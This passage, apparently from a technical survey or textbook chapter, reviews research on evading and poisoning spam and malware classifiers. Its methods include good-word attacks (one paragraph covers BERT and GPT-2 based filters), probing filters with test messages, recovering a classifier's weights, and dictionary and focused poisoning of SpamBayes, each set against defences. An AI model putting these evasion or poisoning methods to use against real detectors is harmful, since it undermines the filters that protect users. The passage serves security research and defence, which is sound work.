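Instead of comparing word frequencies, a spammer can train a substitute filter and use it to find good words. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found good words with a linear SVM and tried them on filters built from the language models BERT and GPT-2. The filters missed all spam when the words were at the very start of a message, 27% to 53% when they came after the first sentence, and 1% to 12% when they were at the end. The rates for words at the end were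 often little higher than without an attack. The filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so text added at the start could keep them from reading most of the spam. The 100% miss rate therefore probably overstates how well good words work on language models.

### Finding good words with test messages

In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and learns which ones the filter blocks. Graham-Cumming tried this on POPFile in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message and included a web bug, a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the message, showing that it arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that reliably got spam through. The method is slow because the spammer has to find a working combination of words by chance, and a blocked message gives almost no information.

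Lowd and Meek avoid this by working at the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. They start with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks. They change the delivered message one word at a time, first removing words that don't occur in the spam and then adding words that do, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so one is barely legitimate and the other barely spam.

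An algorithm called First-N then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely-spam message. If the filter delivers the result, the word is good. The search stops after finding n such words.

In the five-word filter from earlier, suppose the spammer starts with a delivered message containing "meeting", "report" and "thanks", and a blocked one containing "free" and "offer". Removing the three innocent words leaves an empty message, which still passes. Adding "free" raises the score to 2.28, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer then tests each innocent word on this message. "Meeting" lowers the score to −0.23 and counts as good, but "report" and "thanks" leave it above 1, so the spammer doesn't identify them as good. With hundreds of thousands of features, the search usually finds a message much closer to the boundary, where weaker good words are also enough to get it delivered.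 If it doesn't, the spammer can start again from a different pair of messages.

Best-N looks for the strongest good words. It also collects spam-like words by adding each dictionary word to the barely-legitimate message and noting which ones get it blocked. It then adds one spam-like word to the barely-spam message and tries each good word on it. The good words that get this message delivered outweigh the spam-like word. If there are more than n, the algorithm discards the weaker ones, and if there are fewer, it keeps them all and looks for the rest among the weaker ones. It repeats this with other spam-like words until it has n words or ten spam-like words in a row make no difference. It then fills any remaining places at random from the good words still under consideration.

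Lowd and Meek ran each algorithm 100 times on each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, and the average number of test messages needed to find those words.

| Attack | Words needed against Naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed against maxent | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
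| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider even 100,000 reasonable if the resulting list gets 10 million messages past a filter, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Graham-Cumming's defense against active attacks is to give spammers no feedback by blocking web bugs, delivery failure notices and error messages from the mail server. This can protect a private mail system, but *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) points out that it doesn't help a public service such as Hotmail, where a spammer can open an account and send test messages to it.

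### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Maxent missed less spam than Naive Bayes in normal use, but a spammer who could send test messages needed only about a third as many words to get past it as to get past Naive Bayes. The average good word was about equally useful against both filters, with a weight of −0.024 in Naive Bayes and −0.023 in maxent. But the strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.13 in Naive Bayes and −0.63 in maxent, so a single maxent feature could provide 63% of the score reduction needed to disguise the median spam.

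Naive Bayes uses word counts to set each weight separately, but maxent adjusts all the weights together and can make a few of them very large if that improves its labels. A spammer who guesses finds few of the words with these large weights, but test messages reveal them. The nine words that Best-N needed against maxent had an average weight of about −0.11, compared with −0.03 for the 29 words it needed against Naive Bayes.

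Lowd and Meek tried to shrink the extreme weights in their maxent filter with a tighter prior, which is an assumption, made before training, about how large the weights are likely to be. The prior was a normal distribution centred on zero, which penalises large weights. Reducing its variance from 0.1 to 0.01 made the penalty ten times as strong, and every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. For Best-N, that means 14 to 18 words instead of 9, still fewer than the 29 for Naive Bayes. The number of test messages also rose, but never more than threefold. An even tighter prior might help further, but it would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. Later work on Android malware used the same idea, training a classifier to spread its weights evenly.

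### Retraining on disguised spam

Lowd and Meek considered several other defences and rejected most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide good words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the internet. The filter could give random answers some of the time, but the spammer can repeat each test and average the results. Adding more randomness near the boundary might even help the spammer, because inconsistent answers would show that the boundary is close. Gaikwad found the same problem with filters that leave borderline messages unclassified.

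Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. To test it, they disguised spam with random words from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found. They added one word at a time until the message got through, and restored the original message if 100 words weren't enough. Against the original Naive Bayes filter, this reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% with First-N words and 87% with Best-N words, and against maxent by more than 99% with either list.

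They then added 5,000 newer messages to the training data, including the disguised spam, and duplicated them to give them more influence. The retrained filters blocked disguised spam about as well as the original filters had blocked undisguised spam. The largest remaining loss was 0.15%, for maxent against Best-N words. The retrained filters also did slightly better than the originals on undisguised spam.

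These results show that a filter can quickly learn a known list of good words, but the experiment didn't test it against a spammer who responds by looking for new ones, as spammers did in the repeated 2004 game. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of duplicates based on performance on the test messages, which favours the defence. They call the experiment preliminary and note that retraining works only if the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

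Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion with different mail. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam raised recall, the share of spam that a filter catches, by about a third under their heaviest attack for both logistic regression and multinomial Naive Bayes. With 30 words or more, the attack began to backfire because good words had become a sign of spam. They warn that this retraining helps only while spammers keep using the same words. Retraining also gives spammers some influence over the training data, which a poisoning attack can exploit.

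### Judging the parts of a message separately

Adding good words to spam works because a linear filter sums the weights of the words in a message, so enough innocent words can outweigh any number of spam words. Jorgensen and colleagues propose splitting each message into parts and classifying the whole message as spam if any part is spam. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a classifier is trained on groups of examples. They use logistic regression to estimate the probability that each part is legitimate, then multiply these probabilities to get the probability that the whole message is legitimate.

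Suppose one part of a message has a 95% probability of being spam and the other part has a 1% probability. The probability that the message is legitimate is then 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5%, so the filter blocks it. An ordinary linear filter with no bias would multiply the two parts' odds of being spam, 19 to 1 and 1 to 99, to get a spam probability of about 16%, and would deliver the message.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting messages. The simplest cuts the text in half, since spammers usually put good words at the beginning or end. Another sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups by how often each appeared in the two classes during training. The third projects the message onto the average spam message and the average legitimate message, and the fourth subtracts each average from the message.

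The test data were 36,674 messages from a public collection, sorted by date into 11 batches. Each filter trained on one batch and was tested on the next, using the 500 most informative features. The attack added as many as 500 words, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good words, to half of the spam in the test batch. The table shows recall when the threshold is set so that 90% of the messages a filter blocks are spam.

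| Filter | Recall without attack | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Multinomial Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Parts: groups of words | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Parts: halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Parts: projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Parts: subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so a filter that caught all the untouched spam and none of the disguised spam would have a recall of 50%, and Naive Bayes did no better. Only grouping the words gave strong protection, because the added words went into the legitimate-looking group and left the spam-like group unchanged.

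Logistic regression trained only on spam-like words ignored innocent words completely, so the attack also failed against it, but its recall never exceeded 72.3%. The grouped filter kept most of the benefit of innocent words on ordinary mail while limiting the harm they could do.

The protection weakened against a spammer who knew the training data and the 500 features. When every spam message contained all the good words among those features, recall fell to 74.3% for the grouped filter and to less than 6% for logistic regression, Naive Bayes and the SVM. Jorgensen and colleagues consider that this attack defeated all the filters in practice. Splitting messages in half was also vulnerable to good words spread throughout the spam. Inserting three good words before and after every six words of the spam put many in both halves, and recall dropped from 67.3% to 50.6%.

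In all these tests, the attacker only added words. Burago and Lowd, in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (2015), doubt that the defence would work as well on problems other than spam, or against other tricks such as removing spam-like words. Removing those words would weaken the group that the defence relies on.

Burago and Lowd attacked a different kind of filter, which checks whether a message compresses better with a model built from spam or with one built from legitimate mail. This filter accounts for the order of characters, so the effect of a word depends on the text around it. Assuming that the spammer had mail similar to the filter's training data, they could still disguise the median spam message by adding text equal to only 11% of its length.

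### Recovering the weights of a linear classifier

A list of good words can disguise many messages, but it may add more words than a particular message needs. In their other 2005 study, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek ask how close an attacker can get to the smallest change that would disguise one given message. The attacker starts with one accepted and one blocked example, and sees only whether the classifier accepts or blocks each test input. The number of tests must be polynomial in the number of features, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of that number.

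When features are continuous, the attacker can recover the weights almost exactly with line searches, which change one feature at a time until the label flips. For example, a classifier might block inputs whose score, 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.5, is positive. The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. The label flips at x₁ = −0.5, which a binary search finds by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip. Inputs with a larger x₁ are blocked, so the weight of x₁ is positive. The attacker can set it to 1, because multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number changes no decision.

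The attacker then lowers x₁ by 1, to −1.5, which puts the input one unit below the boundary on this new scale. Searching along x₂, the attacker finds that the label flips at x₂ = −0.75. Moving x₂ by −0.75 makes up for one unit, so the weight of x₂ is −1/0.75, or about −1.33, which matches the true ratio of the weights, −4/3. The attacker needs one more search of this kind for each additional feature.

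*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of attacks that copy machine learning models, lists this as the earliest such attack and reports that it needs 11 or more tests per weight. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), the attack was used on several logistic regression models. It took about 2,050 tests on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as when the models also returned probabilities.

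Once the attacker knows the weights, it is easy to find the disguise with the smallest penalty if the penalty is the sum of the changes to each feature, each multiplied by a fixed factor. The attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its factor, because changing any other feature would lower the score less for the same penalty. If the factors are equal, the best way to move the input (2, 1), which scores 3.5, to the boundary is to raise x₂ by 0.875.

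### When features can only be on or off

A word is either in a message or not, so the attacker can't change its value gradually until the label flips. Lowd and Meek prove that with such features, even finding out whether one can ever affect a decision is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that worked in every case would also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose a filter has three words with weights 3, 5 and 9 and a fourth with weight 0.5, and it blocks messages that score above 12. The fourth word changes a decision only when the other words in the message add up to exactly 12. A message containing the words with weights 3 and 9 does, so adding the fourth word gets it blocked. If the threshold were 11, no combination would add up to it, and the fourth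 word would never change a decision. With hundreds of words, finding the right combination or showing that none exists could take far too many tests.

The attacker can still find a good disguise without learning all the weights. If every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with a legitimate message and lists the changes that would turn the attacker's spam into that message. It undoes each change in turn, leaving it undone if the message still gets past the filter. It then tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with one new change, and repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of changes.

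In the five-word filter, suppose the attacker wants to send "free" and "offer" and starts from a legitimate message with "meeting", "report" and "thanks". The two messages differ in five words. The attacker can add "free" and then "offer" to the legitimate message, and it still gets through with a score of −0.63. Removing any of the three innocent words would now get it blocked, but the attacker can remove both "report" and "thanks" by also deleting "free". The resulting message contains "offer" and "meeting" and scores −0.86. It differs from the message the attacker wanted to send by two words, which is the minimum.

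To see why the result can't be worse than twice the minimum, suppose the best disguise has m changes but the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m. Every one of these changes is necessary, so any 2m of them would fail to close the gap between the original spam's score and the threshold. If those 2m changes are split into pairs, at least one pair must contribute less than 1/m of the gap. The best disguise closes the gap with m changes, so at least one of its changes contributes 1/m or more. Replacing the weak pair with that change would give a shorter disguise that still works, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The full proof also covers disguises that share some changes.

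Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of the algorithm on the same two types of Hotmail filter, running it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The cost ratio in the table is the number of changes divided by the minimum possible number.

| Words the attacker may change | Filter | Median changes | Median cost ratio | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
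| 23,000 dictionary words | Maxent | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maxent | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maxent | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No disguise had more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well within the guarantee. Maxent was again easier to beat. These figures exclude 16.3% of the Naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maxent runs, in which the attacker never found two messages that differed by one word and received different labels. In those runs, header features or the subject line probably decided the label, and the attacker could change only the body.

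This attack requires many test messages. With the full dictionary, disguising one message from a Naive Bayes filter typically took four times as many tests as Best-N needed to find a word list that works on many messages, and the worst case took 6.5 million tests.

Nelson and colleagues later showed that an attacker doesn't need to recover the weights when the features are continuous. Suppose the attacker limits the total change to 10 and tests every input that puts all of that change into one feature, in either direction. If the classifier blocks all of these inputs, and the blocked region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the classifier also blocks every mixture of those changes. No disguise exists within that limit, so the attacker tries a larger one. If one of the inputs gets through, the attacker tries a smaller limit. A refined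 version of this search needs fewer tests than Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers. It also works for some classifiers with curved boundaries, including Gaussian Naive Bayes if every feature varies less in the blocked class than in the other.

Recovering a deep network's weights from labels alone is much harder, because the boundary bends wherever one of the network's units switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) gave the first complete demonstration on trained networks of this kind in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random test inputs.

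## Poisoning the SpamBayes filter through its training mail

Frequent retraining protected the Hotmail filters against known good words, but it also gives spammers some control over what a filter learns. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) shows how to use that control against SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker tries to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that users have to switch it off or search the spam folder for real messages, and either way they see the spam. Another attacker might want to hide a single email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

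The attacker only has to send mail that the victim later uses for training. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write any message text but can't choose the headers. They also assume that the victim always labels the attack messages as spam, which is realistic because they are spam.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. It starts by comparing the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that does:

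r(w) = spam share / (spam share + legitimate share)

A word found in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail gets 0.02/0.22, or 0.09. The filter then smooths this value by mixing it with a prior guess x:

f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·r(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how many messages it takes to outweigh the guess.

Up to this point, the method is close to Naive Bayes. Without smoothing, ln[r/(1 − r)] equals the contribution of a present word to the Naive Bayes log-odds. Unlike textbook Naive Bayes, however, SpamBayes ignores absent words, keeps only the most telling of the present ones, and combines their scores with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling the results of independent tests:

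H = P(χ²₂ₙ > −2 Σ ln f(w))

S = P(χ²₂ₙ > −2 Σ ln [1 − f(w)])

message score = (1 + H − S)/2

The sums run over the n words used, and χ²₂ₙ is a chi-squared variable with 2n degrees of freedom. Each sum would follow that distribution if the word scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. H is close to 0 when the word scores are too low to be a coincidence, and S is close to 0 when they are too high. A message score near 1 therefore means spam, and a score near 0 means legitimate mail. The filter labels messages with scores in between "unsure".

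The two methods differ most when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a message has ten words that score 0.99 and eight that score 0.01. In Naive Bayes, eight of the spam-like words cancel the eight innocent ones, and the remaining two give odds of about 9,800 to 1 for spam. In SpamBayes, H and S are both almost zero, so the message scores 0.50 and the filter labels it unsure. Nelson and colleagues consider the unsure label nearly as bad as the spam label when the message is legitimate, because the user may have to search another folder to find it.

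### Why the best poison is easy to find

Suppose SpamBayes has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. The attacker then sends 101 messages that all contain the words "meeting" and "auditor".

| Word | Spam containing it before the attack | Legitimate mail containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
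| auditor | 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The common word's score hardly changes, but the rare word goes from strong evidence of legitimate mail to strong evidence of spam. Most words in a language are rare, so a few attack messages can reverse the scores of a large part of the vocabulary.

Including "auditor" in the attack messages doesn't affect the score of "meeting", because each word's score depends only on its own counts and on the total numbers of spam and legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues add that a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Adding a word to the attack messages therefore never hurts the attacker, and the best attack message contains every word that might appear in the victim's future mail. An attacker who knows only the victim's language sends all the words in a dictionary, and one who knows what a particular email will say sends the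 words of that email.

This shortcut depends on each word being scored independently. In logistic regression and the SVM, adding a word to the poison can change the weights of other words, so the attacker has to search for a good combination of words.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. One version of the attack message contained all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary, and another contained the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions. A third included every possible word to simulate the best possible attack, though no real attacker could write such a message.

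With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, the filter became so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. The Usenet version made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary version did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings people use in email. The version with every word soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

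The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each attack message is very long. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the spelling dictionary version contained 7 times as many, so 101 messages would contain more than three times as many. An operator who looked at message length would notice them at once, though Nelson and colleagues point out that the number of messages is easier to see.

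### Blocking one expected email

In the focused attack, the attacker knows roughly what an email will say before it arrives. For example, a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid can send the victim spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, those names count as evidence of spam.

The researchers chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and let the attacker correctly guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half of the words and added 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The best-informed attacks kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These rates are rough because there were so few targets.

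Partial guesses work because the attack usually raises the spam scores of the words in its messages by a lot, as it did for "auditor", and lowers the scores of the words the attacker failed to guess by only a little. Those scores fall because the attack messages add to the total amount of spam without containing the missed words.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each new message's effect on the filter before allowing it into the training data. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the new one, then compares how well they classify the 50. It does this five times and rejects the new message if the average harm is too great. The training sets are tiny, so the effect of a single message is easy to see.

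Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any limit between those values separates the two groups, and RONI rejected every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

The defense couldn't distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused message damages the scores of words in one email that hasn't arrived yet, so the filter classifies old messages as well as before unless they happen to use the same words. The harm from a dictionary message appears in any sample of old messages because it damages the scores of words throughout the victim's mail.

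Dictionary messages are also easy to catch because each does so much harm alone. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Marginean and colleagues found that RONI missed most attack examples when each did little harm. A version that considered the attacker's target caught more, but still missed most of the weak ones. An attacker can therefore get past RONI by spreading the damage over more messages.

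### Moving the thresholds

The other defence leaves the poison in the training data and changes the thresholds between legitimate, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If all the scores rose by the same amount, spam would still score higher than legitimate mail, and new thresholds could separate them again.

To find the thresholds, the program trains a filter on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For each possible threshold t, it counts the spam below t and the legitimate mail above t, and calculates

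g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

The defense sets the lower and upper thresholds where g is 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.10 and 0.90. In the tests, the filter never labeled legitimate mail as spam and labeled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labeled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, so users still had to sort the spam themselves. This is probably because the attack doesn't raise all word scores equally. The score of "auditor" can rise from 0.02 to 0.83, but a word that already scores 0.95 has almost no room to rise, so the scores of legitimate mail move closer to those of spam.

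### The objection that the filters were too weak

In *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (2017), Miller, Hu and colleagues argue that studies of this kind attack a "straw man". They are responding to a 2011 paper on the security of machine learning, which describes the same dictionary attack with poison making up 5% of the training data. Four of that paper's five authors had worked on the SpamBayes study.

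Miller and colleagues mainly object that Naive Bayes uses a single model for all spam, so one unusual batch of messages distorts the whole model. They propose a mixture of Naive Bayes models that adds a new model when messages fit none of the existing ones. The dictionary messages would get their own model, which the operator could drop when the attack ended. Alternatively, the filter could put messages that don't look like normal spam into an "unknown" class and leave them out of training. Miller and colleagues also doubt that an outsider could control 5% of the training data, and say that the studies assume the attacker knows the classifier completely.

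The objection is strong against the dictionary attack, since a message with 90,000 different words looks like nothing else in the inbox. It is much weaker against the focused attack, whose messages can have the length and vocabulary of ordinary business mail. SpamBayes was also a real filter with many users, and the 2008 study tested two defences. Neither of the study's attacks requires knowledge of the filter's word scores, and getting 101 messages into a mailbox is not difficult. Miller and colleagues didn't test their mixture model against poisoned mail, so whether it would stop a focused attack is unknown.

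### Poisoning a linear SVM

An attacker can poison a support vector machine (SVM) as well as Naive Bayes, but the SVM requires a search. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) look for the single training example that does the most harm. They copy an example from one class, give it the label of the other, and change its features in small steps. At each step, they calculate how a slight change in the example would alter the trained weights, and how the new weights would alter the loss on a separate set of examples. They move the example in the direction that raises this loss fastest, retrain the SVM, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

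The calculation is possible because the SVM's solution changes smoothly as one training example moves, provided the same examples continue to determine the boundary, so each step must be small. For a linear SVM, the harm can keep growing as the example moves further from the real data, so the researchers had to limit how far it could go.

They tested the attack on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search had turned the image into a blend of the two digits, for instance by straightening the lower part of a 7 until it resembled a 1. But the SVM had only 100 training images, so a single image was 1% of the data, and the results varied a lot between runs.

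The attacker in this experiment also knew all the training data and chose the label of the poisoned image. Biggio and colleagues concede that attackers often can't choose the label, since a spammer can't make users label a message as legitimate. An attacker may still do some damage with correct labels. Miller and colleagues studied a linear SVM trained by repeatedly asking an expert to label the unlabeled example closest to the boundary. Their attacker added unhelpful examples on the boundary, and the SVM learned more slowly even though the expert labeled them consistently. Choosing some examples by how much they were expected to improve the classifier removed much of the harm.

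### A bound on the damage

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculate a limit on the damage from any attack, for operators who remove outliers and then train a linear classifier. Suppose there are n clean examples and the attacker adds εn more. For any set of weights θ,

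worst-case loss ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the outlier filter)

Losses are never negative, so the trained classifier's loss on the clean examples can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned examples. Training minimises that total, so any other weights θ would give a total at least as large. For fixed θ, the attacker raises the total most by adding εn copies of the permitted example with the highest loss. The resulting total is an upper bound on the trained classifier's clean loss. The researchers search for the θ that makes this bound smallest, and the high-loss examples they find along the way form an attack they can test.

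Their outlier filter removes examples too far from the average of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class averages. With a filter that knew the true averages, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on MNIST ones and sevens or on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, even when ε was 30%. The certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. The same filter failed on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion, which gives an attacker many ways to build a harmful example that isn't an outlier.

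A real operator has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. At ε = 30%, the attacker could shift those averages far enough to get extreme examples past the filter, and the error on ones and sevens rose from 1% to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the certified damage was still small.

The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new inputs is close to the loss on the training data and that the filter removes few important clean examples. Calculating it requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences during design rather than as a guarantee for a classifier in use.

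### Why some datasets resist

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four leading attacks on undefended models. The attacks did about equally well on the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the results of the most harmful attack on a linear SVM with 3% poison.

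| Dataset | Error before | Added error (percentage points) | Separation / spread | Separation / poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

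The last two columns use the part of the score that comes from the weighted features. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and poison range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores a poisoned example can have. Datasets resist poisoning when separation is large compared with both spread and poison range.

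Email does badly on both measures. Real messages contain few of the thousands of words in the vocabulary, but a poisoned message can contain every word that pushes the score one way, which puts it far outside the range of normal mail. The dictionary messages sent to SpamBayes also exploited the ability to put so many words in one message.

Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to this weakness. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages nearest the boundary, the error before poisoning fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still added 33.1 percentage points. Removing outliers from the full dataset as a defence only reduced the error after poisoning from 34.8% to 28.8%. They proved that separation, spread and poison range determine the damage for a simplified classifier with one normally distributed feature. For real datasets, they showed a correlation and an upper bound but did not prove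 causation.

### Poisoning by changing labels

Some attackers can change the labels of existing training examples but can't add new ones. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study how many training labels must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives one chosen input the label the attacker wants. They prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in every case, and they calculate lower and upper bounds on that minimum.

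For the upper limit, they add many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Changing the labels of those examples is one way to meet the condition. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small groups, find the exact minimum for each, and add the results.

Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the labels, for telling handwritten zeros from fours, to 31%, for loan applications. Changing the labels of two out of about 1,400 examples could cause one particular zero to be classified as a four. The gap between the limits is often wide. For census records, the average lower limit was 87 labels and the average upper limit was 2,542, out of 80,136.

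The low numbers also overstate the danger, because training may not produce the classifier that the attacker needs. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels in the zeros-and-fours data and trained new classifiers, those classifiers gave the chosen input the attacker's label only 17% of the time. On a collection of tweets, the attack succeeded almost every time, but it changed about 24% of the labels.

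An attacker can also poison a filter just by deleting or repeating genuine messages in its training set. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks on a logistic regression filter trained on 979 text messages. An attack aimed at the word "send" needed only ten deletions or repetitions, about 1% of the training set.

### How close known attacks come to the worst case

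Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tested poisoning on eight datasets. The poisoned examples were split evenly between the two labels, and the attacker chose only their features. With poison equal to 5% of the clean training data, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on the Spambase emails, 13 on measurements of banknotes and 1.4 on breast cancer biopsies. Increasing the poison to 20% hardly changed the loss for Spambase but raised it to 29 points for banknotes and 10 for biopsies.

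Some of the poisoned examples had feature values that no real email or biopsy could have, which favours the attacker. But the search finds attacks that small changes can't improve, and a very different attack might do more damage. Costa and colleagues therefore also tried to find the best possible attack and prove that it was the best. They rewrote the problem so that its only difficult terms were products of two unknowns, which gave much tighter limits on the possible damage within an hour of computing per case. Proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult, even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

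In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculated exactly how much harm a poisoning attack can do to small neural networks. They wrote the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst attack and proves that no other attack does more harm.

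## An Android malware detector and the effect of spreading its weights

Hotmail's maxent filter was more accurate than its Naive Bayes filter but easier to evade, because it gave a few words very large weights. Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps, has the same weakness. Daniel Arp, Konrad Rieck and others introduced it in 2014, and researchers have tested many attacks and defences on it. *DeepTrust* (2025) calls it the most popular framework for detecting Android malware.

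### What Drebin looks for in an app

Drebin inspects an app without running it. It reads the compiled code and the manifest, a file that lists the app's components and requested permissions. It extracts text strings that name permissions, hardware, sensitive system calls, network addresses and so on, and treats each string as a yes/no feature. The method is light enough to run on a phone, but it misses malicious code that the app downloads or decrypts only while running.

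In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) found more than a million such features in 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. They kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between the two classes, which hardly affected accuracy.

Even among these, the SVM relied heavily on a few, and its largest weight was about 2.5. The SVM is trained to give every malicious app a score of at least 1 and every harmless app a score of −1 or less, so a single change worth 2.5 can move an app from a safely malicious score of 1 to a safely harmless −1.5. When Demontis and colleagues attacked the SVM, the features they added most often included a permission called USE_CREDENTIALS and a declaration that the app uses a touchscreen. Adding either to the manifest is trivial and leaves the malware working as before.

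### Capping every weight

Demontis and colleagues keep the SVM's training objective, ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y·score(x)), but put a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

lower limit ≤ wᵢ ≤ upper limit, for every feature i

They call the result Sec-SVM. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and, after each step, moves any weight outside the limits to the nearest limit.

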